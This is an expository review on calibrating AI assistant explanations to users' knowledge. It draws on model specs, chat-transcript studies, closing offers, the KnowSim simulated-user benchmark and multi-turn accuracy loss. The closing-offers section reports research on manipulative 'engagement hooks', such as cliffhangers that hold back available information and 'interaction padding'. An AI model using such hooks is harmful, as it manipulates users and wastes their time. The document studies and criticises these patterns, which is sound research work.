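OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their assistants should behave. In the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks for thorough and educational answers but tells the assistant to avoid redundant text, which wastes the user's time. If a request is unclear, the assistant should usually attempt an answer and say what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would cause serious problems. OpenAI also recommends giving an answer that is useful under each plausible interpretation, when possible.

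In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider the user's underlying goals and unstated standards as well as the literal request. Claude should share relevant information by default, without needless caveats or lectures. Anthropic also warns against making unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect evidence. Both companies revise their documents, so details may have changed.

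These principles leave the hard part, working out who is asking, to the model. An assistant needs some idea of this to follow OpenAI's guidance on length. The advice to write an answer that works under several interpretations is easier to apply, and it supports giving a term together with a short description, as speakers did in the naming experiments.

The same principles apply to closing offers. "Let me know if you have any questions" is redundant, since people can already see the box to type in. If a fact might change the user's decision, sharing relevant information by default means stating it in the answer, as with the paracetamol warning, rather than offering to provide it.

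### Should an assistant guess silently?

Silent guessing is attractive because people get an answer at roughly the right level without doing anything, but it carries risks that a slider largely avoids.

One risk is stereotyping, which is unfair to people who don't fit the pattern. As a comparison, Park and colleagues tested a method that gave the model the user's age, gender, nationality, native language and field of study, among other details, and told it to consider how these might relate to what the person knew. Its guesses were off by an average of 1.251, which is worse than calling everybody a novice.

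Typing data can lead to a different kind of unfairness. People who have a tremor or are writing in a second language may pause and correct themselves often. A system that lowers its estimate of a user's knowledge when they hesitate could give these people simpler answers than they need. Park and colleagues acknowledge this danger for people with motor impairments, and note that tiredness or an unfamiliar keyboard can also affect the data.

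Recording how users type also raises a privacy problem. People's typing rhythms differ enough that researchers use them to identify individuals, so a keystroke log is more sensitive than it looks. It can also include words the user deleted before sending the message. Park and colleagues suggest processing the data on the user's own device. An 18% reduction in error seems a small benefit for collecting such sensitive data, particularly when the text of the question provides most of the information about what the user knows.

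The most serious objection is that users may not notice a wrong guess about their level. ExPerT instructs the model not to mention the user's level in its answer. Park and colleagues had a good reason for this, because students who saw the level would have known which answer was matched to it. In an ordinary product, hiding the level would leave users unable to correct it.

Overestimating what a user knows is harder to detect than underestimating it. A statistician can see that the assistant is explaining the basics, but a student can misread a concise answer without noticing. An assistant that is unsure should therefore lean towards including a short explanation, especially for terms that people often misunderstand without realising it.

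Asking users to state their level avoids the secrecy, but most people with a quick question don't want to fill in a form first. Their answers also go out of date. Some of Park's students raised their ratings during a session as they learned more, and others lowered them when they met something unfamiliar.

People can also misjudge their own knowledge, as the surveys of researchers and statisticians showed. Park's students judged theirs more accurately. On a nine-question quiz after the tasks, those who considered themselves proficient or expert averaged more than 7, while those who considered themselves novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8. People may find it easier to rate their knowledge of a narrow topic than to judge whether they understand statistics. The quiz can't show which kind of answer taught the students more, because every student had seen both kinds.

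The slider takes little effort to use because the assistant answers first and people adjust the answer afterwards. They only have to judge whether the text is too hard or too easy, and don't need to know their own level. This doesn't help a student who misreads an answer that feels easy. But it lets the statistician correct the assistant's bad guess with one movement, and the assistant needs no information about their age, job or typing.

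A sensible design would combine these approaches. The assistant could make a modest guess from the wording of the question and the conversation so far, show the level it has chosen, and let the user change it. If the student then asks what one term means, the assistant could explain that term without treating the student as a novice in everything else. This would keep the convenience of guessing while making mistakes easy to see and correct. Developers would still need to test whether people notice and use the control, since the 16 participants had watched a video about the slider before they began.

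## Transcripts of people using language models: question series and closing offers

Most assistants have no complexity slider, so a user who finds an answer too basic or too difficult can only type something else or give up. Researchers who read real exchanges can see what people type next, and sometimes how they interpreted the answer.

### What ordinary users typed in 2023

For *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, Okada (2024) collected 58 chats from 45 people between October 2023 and March 2024. The participants already used chatbots but didn't work or study in computing. They talked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo about whatever they liked and chose which chats to hand over. Okada read the transcripts turn by turn, then counted the ways people tried to find out what the system could do.

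In 22% of the chats, the user made a *pre-request*, asking whether the system could help before asking for the help itself. One user typed "Do you know anything about knitting?", got a yes, and only then asked about intermediate techniques. People also do this with each other, partly to spare the other person from having to refuse. Schegloff, in *Preliminaries to Preliminaries*, recalls that boys used to answer "Can I ask you a question?" with "You already did". The joke has a point in a typed chat, because the user has sent a whole message just to get a "yes". Okada found no pre-requests in a comparison sample of 58 chats by more expert users, so people may drop the habit with experience. But the experts were testing models on a website that ranks models, which could also explain the difference.

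In 14% of the chats, people quizzed the system with questions they could probably answer themselves, such as "What is Hello in spanish?" An assistant that took these questions as a sign of ignorance would misjudge the user, just as it would if our statistician were testing it. The 14% is an estimate because Okada had to judge from the question alone whether the person knew the answer.

The thesis is now mainly of historical interest. Many of the users' difficulties came from an old model that kept explaining what it couldn't do. The participants were also mostly highly educated people Okada recruited through friends, social media and a survey site popular with graduate students.

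### Patients on the telephone with Dora

Dora is a voice assistant that phones patients after cataract surgery to ask about their recovery. *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent* (Hazel, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) compares calls made by earlier and later versions, using transcripts that include pauses and intonation. When an earlier version asked patients how they were feeling, they typically waited more than a second and said "good". Patients talking to a later version often said more. Some thanked Dora or asked how it was doing, and one replied, "okay. apart from dry eyes?"

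That last reply is useful because the patient volunteered a symptom. If people say more when they expect a system to understand them, the system has more evidence to work with. But the developer had changed Dora's voice, speed, language model and instructions together, so we can't tell from the calls which change mattered, or whether any did. Hazel and colleagues chose representative excerpts and did not count replies. Patients in the later excerpts gave fuller answers but still paused for over a second, so they weren't noticeably quicker to reply.

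### Learning about charts by asking questions

*Touching or Chatting* (He, McCracken and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation of our three askers. The researchers watched 12 blind and low-vision adults learn about two unfamiliar kinds of chart. Participants read instructions, handled a 3D-printed model of one of the charts, and could question a chatbot running on GPT-5.2. They then explored new data with the chatbot's help. The researchers collected 276 messages and interviewed every participant.

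One man was using a chatbot to learn about a heatmap, a grid of shaded cells, which showed how often five actors appeared in different kinds of film. Beside it was a dendrogram, a tree of lines that joins similar rows. He asked whether all heatmaps have dendrograms and whether the distances between the lines meant anything. Then he asked whether it was normal that some lines didn't join a row, and why Dwayne Johnson's line eventually reached almost everyone except Julia Roberts. The chatbot gave him plenty of technical detail, but he was still confused and believed that every row should connect directly to every other row. The interviewers explained that the most similar actors pair up first and the pairs then merge into larger groups. He immediately put this in his own words: "And then Dwayne connects to the group of all four".

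His questions had been getting closer to the mistake, and in the third he nearly stated it. But comparing the chatbot with the interviewers isn't quite fair, because he had told the interviewers what he expected to see. The chatbot could have learned this by asking him how he thought the lines should connect, much as Maynard's clinicians asked parents for their view before giving a diagnosis.

Other participants gave the chatbot no sign of what they understood. Four asked no questions while learning either chart, and five asked about only one of the two. Most of them said the instructions were clear enough, but their answers to the researchers' test questions weren't always correct. One woman found her chart hard but didn't ask about it "because I don't know what to ask it". Another participant wanted the chatbot to check that she knew A before it jumped to B.

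### Do assistants ask too few questions?

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used a language model to label turns in three sets of conversations. Two were logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person played the assistant. The AI assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, while their users did so in 6%. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models are three times less likely than humans to clarify.

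This comparison is misleading, because users and assistants have different jobs. The people who played the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns. The AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The three sets used different tasks, which may explain some of this gap, but the AI assistants still seem to have departed from human practice mainly by answering too much.

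*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom asked a question when an instruction was ambiguous. They often acted first and then checked whether they had done the right thing. Models that reason before replying were more likely to ask. In an explanation, acting first would mean giving a short answer based on the most likely reading and then checking that reading, for example by adding "I've assumed you want this for reading a paper, not for an exam."

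Asking first also has a less obvious drawback. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock and having it fitted within a week. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to fit the lock themselves. Each participant received three answers, two of which contained a planted mistake that broke a stated requirement.

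People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time checking the answers, wrote fewer follow-up requests and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones. They were most likely to accept a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. Zheng and colleagues planted the same number of mistakes in both groups' answers, so they couldn't measure how many mistakes good questions would prevent. But a student might likewise read an explanation less critically after an assistant has asked about their course, and then send fewer of the follow-up questions that would reveal a misunderstanding.

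### What the next question shows

A follow-up question can show what the user took from the last answer, which a reply like "I see" would not. In one of Okada's chats, a user wanted a list of restaurants within a mile. The system responded that it had no access to real-time data. The user asked what that meant, received a definition, and then asked, "Why can't you send me historical data?" The user had evidently understood the definition and drawn a sensible conclusion from it, since an old list of restaurants would have been good enough. The question also shows that the user still mistakenly thought the system had stored records to send.

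A follow-up question is poor evidence of how the user took the answer if they would have asked it whatever the assistant had said. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that many follow-ups make sense without the assistant's earlier replies. GPT-5.2 still won about 30% of comparisons on follow-up prompts when given only the user's messages.

A user may also use a technical term in a follow-up because the assistant just used it. In a study of ChatGPT logs, *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) found that people were on average 14 percentage points more likely than usual to use a common noun when the chatbot had just used it, close to the 10 to 13 points found between people. If the nurse repeats "null hypothesis" just after the assistant writes it, that is weak evidence that she knows the term. It would be stronger evidence if she had used it first.

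A sensible follow-up question doesn't prove that the answer was good. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2024), in *Large language models in everyday life*, recall experiments by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which people received preset replies in a random order and worked hard to make sense of them. A user's next question therefore shows how they understood the answer, which may differ from the answer's content.

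Users often don't ask a follow-up question. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked an assistant about buying something. In 49 of them, the user sent no further message on the matter. Users also seldom comment on answers. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a count of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained any feedback. An assistant therefore often can't rely on follow-ups to correct its first answer.

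### What the order of questions shows

The order of a user's questions can show what they are trying to do. Sterken and Kirkpatrick describe a theory in which a conversation is organised around a question the parties are trying to settle, even if nobody says it aloud. If two people are deciding where to eat and one says their knee hurts, the other will understand that the restaurant should be close. Our nurse is trying to decide whether to change the dressing, and her questions about the trial make more sense once the assistant has worked that out.

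In *Constituting and maintaining activities across sequences*, Heritage and Sorjonen (1994) found that questions beginning with "and" in informal medical encounters tended to be routine agenda items, while questions prompted by the last answer normally did not begin that way. In an invented example, a health visitor who asks "And is he feeding well?" is moving down her list, but if she asks "How often does he wake?", she is probably following up on something the mother just said.

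In a chat with an assistant, the user usually has the list of questions. A typed "and" may therefore mean that the user is ready for the next question, while "so" often introduces a conclusion they want to check. This is only a reasonable guess, because the professionals in the 1994 study were speaking, and some people begin many of their messages with "and".

### Four questions about one p-value

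Suppose the assistant knows nothing about the user, who is our nurse. She is reading a trial in which 99 of 160 patients healed with the new dressing and 80 of 160 with the old one (p ≈ 0.03). The assistant first tries answering only what she asks.

She begins with "What does a p-value of 0.03 mean?" This tells the assistant very little. It gives the usual definition in plain words.

Her second question is "OK, but is that a big difference?" A statistician would be unlikely to ask this, so the assistant can now assume that she has a practical purpose and less statistical training. It still can't tell whether she thinks 0.03 is the size of the difference. In a good reply, the assistant would say that it isn't and ask how many people got better in each group.

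She then types, "99 out of 160 healed with the new dressing and 80 out of 160 with the old one. So there's only a 3% chance it's a fluke?" The assistant should raise its estimate of how well she reads a table of results, because she found the right figures. It should lower its estimate of how well she understands p-values, because she has misread this one in the usual way even after a correct definition. Repeating the definition probably won't help. The assistant can point out that the 3% was calculated by assuming that the dressing makes no difference, so it can't also be the chance that the assumption is true. It can then give her the more useful result that about 12 more patients in every hundred healed with the new dressing, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 23 more.

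Her fourth question is "And would it work on our patients? Most of them are diabetic." Moving on to a new question doesn't show that she understood the correction, so the assistant should keep its estimate of her understanding of that point low. But the question does show why she is asking, and that she knows far more about the patients than the assistant does. The assistant should tell her to check whether the trial included people with diabetes and how they did, which she can do without more statistics.

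The nurse asked about the result first, then its size, then whether she could trust it, and finally whether it applied to her ward. That order is sensible for making a decision, though it would probably be different in a statistics course.

#### Answering the later questions in advance

The assistant could instead have tried to cover all four questions in its first reply. This would have been better if the nurse had been about to close the window, because she would have left with a warning that a p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. She would also have typed less. Sharma and colleagues also note that models can perform worse when users supply information in pieces.

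But when she asked the first question, the assistant didn't know about the dressing, the healing rates or the diabetic patients. It could have offered only general advice about effect sizes and whether a trial's patients resemble one's own. The student would have had to work through advice that was mostly unnecessary, and the statistician would have learned nothing from it.

A long first answer also removes evidence of what the user understood. The nurse might read a warning about flukes, understand it and skip her third question, or she might keep her misreading and skip the question anyway. In both cases the assistant would see the same message, her question about diabetes.

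The best first answer would anticipate only some of the later questions. It should include one sentence saying that a p-value of 0.03 isn't the chance that the result is a fluke and another on the size of the effect, since a user who misreads the p-value may not think to ask. The assistant should leave the question about diabetic patients until she raises it, because the answer depends on facts that only she can supply.

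### How common closing offers are

The assistant could also have ended its first answer by offering to explain one of these points. ChatGPT has made such offers so often that users have complained. *Continuation prompt strategy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes endings such as "Would you like me to also…" on almost all responses from early 2025. The case it gives for them is that they suggest a logical next step before the user has to type a command. Another post, *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, calls these endings artificial but grants that they may help people who don't know how to respond.

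OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a March 16 update to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". In *Serious Report*, a user of the later GPT-5.6 complains that a large percentage of its responses end with two or three suggestions.

These posts can't establish how often assistants make closing offers, because people who don't mind them have little reason to post. Rates also vary with the model and the subject. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that the open model OLMo-2-32b invited the user to continue in only 14% of its replies, and less often as the conversation went on. The researchers thought this rate was too low, since a person in distress might feel that the model was withdrawing.

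### What users do with them

Some of the people learning about charts liked the chatbot's offers. One described how it asked whether he wanted to know more and he answered "yeah, tell me more, yes". He compared the experience to following links on Wikipedia. Another participant said that the chatbot's replies could guide her to an area she hadn't thought of. Hanna's friend benefited in the same way from hearing about the oatcakes.

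A third participant answered "Yes" three times to continue in the directions the chatbot suggested. Each "Yes" was much easier to type than a question, but it gave the chatbot almost no information about what she had understood or wanted to find out.

Closing offers come at the end of an answer, so they can't reach someone who hasn't asked anything, like the woman who found her chart hard. For such learners, He and colleagues suggest that an assistant could show some possible questions, or ask easy ones to check their understanding.

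### When an offer becomes a habit

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of harmful patterns in AI conversations, lists "engagement hooks", which prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. One is the cliffhanger, in which the assistant holds back information it could have given at once. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) similarly counts "interaction padding" among manipulative designs, and tests it with a scenario about debugging a short piece of code.

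By this standard, the same offer can be reasonable at one point and a hook at another. After the nurse's first question, the assistant has no healing rates, so it can reasonably offer to work out the size of the effect if she sends them. If it asks "Would you like to know how big the difference is?" after she has typed in the figures, it makes her repeat her request.

An offer is also habitual if it would fit any answer or any user. "Would you like more detail?", for example, could follow an explanation of p-values or a recipe for soup. An assistant that makes such an offer after the user says "Thanks, that's all" is ignoring the user's attempt to end the conversation.

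How the user responds to earlier offers is also useful evidence. If the nurse ignores an offer and types a different question, the assistant should follow her question. After she has ignored two or three offers, it should probably stop making them unless it has something specific and important to mention. A user can easily ignore an occasional typed offer, though ignoring a spoken one would seem rude.

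### Do findings about speech apply to typing?

Some evidence suggests that people carry their conversational habits over to chatbots. Okada's users opened with greetings, thanked the system and told it "no worries" when it apologised. The people in Blevins's logs picked up ChatGPT's nouns about as readily as people pick up each other's. However, one of the two sets of human conversations in that comparison was also typed, in an online technical support channel. The result therefore supports applying findings about how people talk to each other to how they talk to AI, but it is weaker evidence that findings about speech apply to typing.

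Findings about spoken conversation may not apply to these chats, because the turns are structured differently. Okada noticed that the system's turns were long and did several things at once, while the users' were short, and thought the chats might be closer to email than to speech. An assistant also gets no nod partway through its turn as a signal to stop.

This difference gives an assistant good reason to include more in an answer than a speaker would. Each new message takes effort to write, and many users never send one. Readers can also skim, so an unnecessary paragraph burdens them less than unrequested advice burdens a mother, who can't skip ahead while the health visitor is talking.

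But a reader can't interrupt. A listener confused by the second sentence of an explanation can say "The what?" straight away, while a student reading an answer may get ten more sentences that build on the confusion. Newer products allow some intervention. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 Thinking can show a plan at the start so users can redirect it while it works. This helps someone who can see that the plan is wrong, but not a student who misunderstands a sentence in the finished answer.

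Skimming is also easiest for the people who least need the explanation. The statistician recognises a definition of the p-value and skips it, while the student has to read every sentence because they don't know which ones matter. Extra detail therefore slows the beginner more than the expert, so an assistant can't make a long answer suitable for beginners simply by adding explanations. It should put the direct answer first and keep each addition short and in its own sentence or paragraph, so that readers can recognise and skip it.

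The people in the chart study used screen readers, which read text aloud, and several found answers with many numbers hard to follow. One wanted the chatbot to consolidate the information instead of reading out the numbers rapidly, one after another. She heard typed answers as speech and couldn't easily skim them, so the case for saying little at first was as strong as it is on the telephone.

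## Tests with simulated users and scripted conversations

If the nurse asked one assistant her four questions and then tried another, she would start the second conversation remembering what the first assistant had told her. A simulated user avoids this problem because researchers can set its starting knowledge, run a conversation, and start again from the same point with another assistant.

In *KNOWSIM*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user that learns as the conversation goes on. They used it to test how well assistants tailor information to people who know different amounts.

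### How KnowSim represents knowledge

KnowSim starts with a question and a full reference answer. A language model breaks the answer into concepts, usually 10 to 30, and links each one to its prerequisites to form a graph. Concept A is a prerequisite of concept B if someone who misunderstood A would also misinterpret B. For example, "null hypothesis" is a prerequisite of "p-value". The graph for a competition problem about the probability of a particular arrangement of coloured lamps has 14 concepts. In that problem, the user has to know how to count combinations before they can count the possible colour arrangements.

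The simulated user is in one of four states for each concept. The table gives each state's value, the load a concept in that state adds when it comes up, and the share of concepts that start in it for each kind of user.

| State | Value | Load | Novice | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 0 | 1.75 | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Struggling | 1 | 1.00 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Partial understanding | 2 | 0.70 | 10% | 15% | 10% |
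| Knows well | 3 | 0.35 | 10% | 55% | 80% |

A language model writes the user's messages. Its instructions forbid it to bring up concepts the user is unaware of, and tell it to make realistic mistakes with those the user is struggling with. After each answer, the model judges whether the assistant explained each concept well, only touched on it, or left it out. Fixed rules then update the states:

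1. A good explanation moves a concept up one state. A passing mention only moves it from "unaware" to "struggling".
2. Prerequisites set a ceiling. The user can know a concept well only if they know all its prerequisites well, and can partly understand it only if they at least partly understand all of them.
3. If an answer contains too much, concepts move up by only a fraction of a step.
4. Concepts never move down, so the user never forgets.

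The conversation ends when the user knows at least 80% of the concepts well, when progress has stalled, or after 15 turns.

### How much is too much?

The user's capacity is 0.55 times the number of concepts in the graph, rounded to a whole number, with a minimum of 2. For the lamp problem, 0.55 × 14 is 7.7, so the capacity is 8. The load of a turn is the sum of the loads in the table for every concept mentioned, plus an extra amount for concepts the user reasons about or repeats. If the load is greater than the capacity, this formula gives the size of each step:

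step = 1 / (1 + ((load − capacity) / capacity)²)

Suppose an answer names eight concepts that the user is unaware of. The load is 8 × 1.75 = 14, which exceeds the capacity of 8 by 6. Dividing the excess by the capacity gives 0.75, so each concept moves up by 1 / (1 + 0.75²) = 0.64 of its normal step. Four such concepts have a load of 7, which is within the capacity. Five have a load of 8.75, which is slightly over, but each concept still moves up by 0.99 of its normal step. For a user who knew all eight concepts well, the original answer would have a load of only 2.8.

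Partial progress carries over to later turns. If a concept changes state once its fractions add up to a full step, an assistant that names the same eight concepts in two consecutive answers moves them all to "struggling", because each concept gains 0.64 of a step per answer, or 1.28 in total. An assistant that names four of the concepts in the first answer and the other four in the second gets the same result. Under these rules, an assistant can make up for overloading the user by repeating itself, whereas a real reader might have given up after the first answer.

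The idea of limited capacity comes from research on learning, but figures such as 1.75 and 0.55 are design choices. Lee and colleagues made capacity depend on the size of the graph because some graphs divide a subject more finely than others. People can't take in more at once just because a subject is bigger, but a graph with 28 concepts gives the user a capacity of 15, so the answer that was too much for the user in the lamp problem would fit.

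### Three measures of calibration

*Knowledge gain* adds up how far the user has moved on every concept:

knowledge gain = sum of max(0, final value − starting value)

A user who goes from "unaware" to "partial understanding" on three concepts gains 6 points. But a passing mention is enough to raise a concept's score from 0 to 1, so an assistant can earn points by naming terms without explaining them.

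*Delivery calibration* combines two proportions. P is the share of explained concepts that the user absorbed, and R is the share of teachable concepts that the user absorbed, both added up over all turns:

delivery calibration = 2PR / (P + R)

A concept counts as absorbed if the user's understanding of it improved, they didn't already know it well, and they knew enough of its prerequisites to understand it at least partly. An assistant therefore loses marks for explaining things the user already knows or can't yet follow, and for leaving out things the user could have learned.

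The penalty for leaving things out lowers the score of an assistant that explains concepts gradually, and speakers who practise minimization would also score badly. In a simplified case, five concepts are within the user's reach and each needs one good explanation. An assistant that explains all five in one answer, without overloading the user, scores 1. Another explains one per answer, and the user absorbs every explanation, so P is 1. But the concepts still teachable at each turn add up to 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15, so R is 5/15 and the score is 0.5.

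*Cognitive overload* compares the load with the capacity:

cognitive overload = average over turns of min(1, load / capacity)

The name is slightly misleading, because an answer that fits can still score highly. The four unfamiliar lamp concepts score 0.875, and eight or more would score 1.

### Does the simulated user match real ones?

Lee and colleagues compared KnowSim with 705 conversations in which people discussed either a hard maths problem or a question from a professional field. Some participants tried three ways of explaining: one adapted to the user, one covered everything around the question, and one mostly asked questions. Others tried three models. Participants rated every conversation, and those doing maths also took tests before and after.

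The researchers then checked whether simulated users ranked the assistants in the same order as people did. Where people showed a clear difference between two assistants, KnowSim ranked them the same way in 27 of 37 maths comparisons (73%) and 26 of 35 professional ones (74%). Guessing would get about half right. Agreement was highest for novices, at 23 of 25, but only 50% for intermediate maths users. Lee and colleagues suggest that novices mainly care whether they can follow, which KnowSim models, while people who know more also judge a conversation on other things.

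This is reasonable evidence that KnowSim can compare assistants for groups of beginners, but not that it can predict how one person will respond. Many of the comparisons also involve the same participants, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would. Tracking knowledge made little difference to judgements of overall quality. KnowSim's judgements matched people's in 17 of 22 comparisons, and those of a simpler simulated user that never learned matched in 16. KnowSim's main advantage is that it can show which concepts went wrong.

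### What nine assistants did

Lee and colleagues tested nine models on 60 questions, with extended reasoning switched off. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average rank, but no model was best for everyone. For novices, DeepSeek V4 produced the largest knowledge gain (15.5), with an overload score of 0.945, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest overload score (0.875), with a gain of 13.2.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the best average rank for advanced users, but those users' learning gains differed very little, ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. An advanced user starts knowing about 80% of the concepts well, and the conversation ends when the user reaches 80%, so it can end almost immediately.

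The researchers also worked out what happened to each concept the assistants explained. Novices lacked the prerequisites for 37% of the concepts and lost another 28% to overload. Only 11% moved them forward. For advanced users, 89% of the concepts were redundant and 3% moved them forward.

These percentages depend heavily on what the simulated users knew at the start. About 80% of the time, an assistant that picked concepts at random would pick one that an advanced user already knew. The 89% therefore doesn't measure how much of a real answer would be redundant for our statistician, but it suggests that the models did little to avoid what the user knew. The direction of the errors fits the expertise reversal effect. Telling an assistant to explain less would help advanced users, but it wouldn't give novices the prerequisites they lack.

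### Calibration and recipient design

Lee and colleagues consider an answer well calibrated if its content is new to the user, within their reach, and not too much to process at once. The first condition is close to Sacks's rule against telling people what they already know. The second resembles Clark and Haviland's requirement that listeners have something in memory to attach new information to. The third resembles minimization but only sets an upper limit, whereas a speaker who minimizes stops once the listener has enough, even if the listener could take in more.

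How much a listener needs to know depends on what they want to do, but KnowSim treats every user as working towards the whole reference answer. A graph built from a textbook answer about p-values might omit the number of wounds that healed or the nurse's diabetic patients. The simulated maths users engaged with 71 to 78% of the concepts in a graph, while real users engaged with only 48 to 56% because they skipped concepts they found irrelevant.

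KnowSim also has no state for someone who is confident and wrong, such as a student who is sure that a p-value is the probability of the null hypothesis. A "struggling" user has met the term but feels that they don't yet understand it. If an explanation contains a mistake, KnowSim treats the explanation as a passing mention, and the simulated user doesn't come to believe the mistake.

Recipient design also has gaps. Jenny needed no preparation to understand that her delivery had arrived, so recordings of people sharing everyday news are little help in working out which ideas a learner must understand first, or how many fit into one answer.

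A designer could use recipient design to work out what the person needs, then use KnowSim's conditions to check a draft answer. For the nurse, the assistant would first choose the difference in healing rates, then check whether she needs to understand anything else before a confidence interval will make sense. But a real assistant can't look up what she knows, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that estimating a real person's knowledge in open conversation is still difficult.

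### Users who don't yet know what they want

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated users who would recognise what they wanted but couldn't yet describe it. One asks for a poem about an animal. This user would like a poem about a pet, and would prefer one about a cat, but can't say so until the assistant suggests the idea or uses it in a draft. If the assistant asks "What type of pet?", the user can't answer.

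Kim and colleagues told two models to help users discover what they wanted. Llama mostly asked clarifying questions, and the share of hidden wishes it uncovered in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen offered concrete options, and the share it uncovered in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. The simulated user's rules prevented it from answering the open questions, which guaranteed part of this result. But Kim and colleagues also trained models to help in this way and tried them with 75 real people, who were more satisfied and finished writing tasks sooner than with the comparison models.

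This supports ending with a specific offer, as Hanna did with her oatcakes, rather than an open question such as "What else would you like to know?"

### Simulated users are too easy to please

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Assistants therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback.

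*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online shopping tasks. The simulated users made assistants look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse than they were on hard ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

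Simulated users are therefore a poor test of any design that relies on people to say when they don't understand. IBM's approach of answering briefly and waiting for "What does that mean?" could work well with a simulated user who always asks, but fail with a student who is too embarrassed or bored to ask.

### When information arrives in pieces

Simulated users are more trustworthy when they only have to pass on fixed information. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, for example, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took tasks that models could do from a single message and had a simulated user reveal the details a piece at a time. In one task, the user asks how much profit a friend, Josh, made on a house. Later messages add that he paid $80,000, that he spent $50,000 on repairs, and that the value rose by 150%.

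Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task. When the researchers put the same pieces in one message as a list, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled. Two users who gave the same facts in the same order could therefore get answers of very different quality.

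The models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then stick to their guesses. For instance, an assistant that calculates Josh's profit before hearing about the repairs might leave them out of every later calculation. Longer answers also tended to contain more assumptions.

Newer models still have the problem, though it is often less severe. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team tested more recent models, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports losses in all five models tested, ranging from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B on a scale from 0 to 1.

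The size of the loss depends on the task and the model. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models on questions that require several linked facts. The loss was 17% when the models worked from memory and 11.7% when they could search documents using everything the user had said so far. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), GPT-4o lost 16.8 percentage points of accuracy on medical exam questions when the possible answers came one at a time, while GPT-5.2 lost 2.3.

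An assistant's own earlier answers can contribute to the problem. Li and colleagues replaced them with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some final answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway, but in a smaller test that allowed for this, removing the earlier answers still helped on average. Removing all of them is a crude remedy, though, because some were useful.

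Our nurse also reveals her situation in pieces, first the p-value, then the healing rates, then the diabetic patients. Her case is easier than Josh's because each of her questions can be answered separately, whereas his profit depends on every detail. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' follow-up questions, which are closer to hers. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, but the follow-up questions may have been harder.

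These results show a drawback of answering briefly and letting the user ask for more. The drawback is probably small if the user only wants a term explained, and larger if the right answer depends on facts the user hasn't mentioned yet. In that case, the assistant should avoid giving a complete answer based on guesses.

An assistant can also restate the facts as the conversation goes on. In Laban and colleagues' tests, performance improved by 15 to 20% when the user repeated all the earlier details in every message. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reduced the loss in performance by having a separate program rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. Similarly, before answering the nurse's last question, an assistant could say, "So about 12 more patients in every hundred healed, and most of yours are diabetic."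 She can then correct any misunderstanding. Better training may eventually make this less necessary. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training models on their own behaviour with complete instructions largely closes the gap.

### "Are you sure?"

When a user doubts an answer, an assistant should correct it if it was wrong and stand by it if it was right. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested this form of repair with five models and 5,111 maths problems, about half of which had no solution. After each answer, a scripted user asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of that particular answer, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?" The researchers chose 36 because it was never the right answer.

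The models seldom started a repair themselves when the question made no sense. Asked how many crayons are in 16 rows of −6 crayons each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered −96. No model responded appropriately to more than 45% of the impossible problems.

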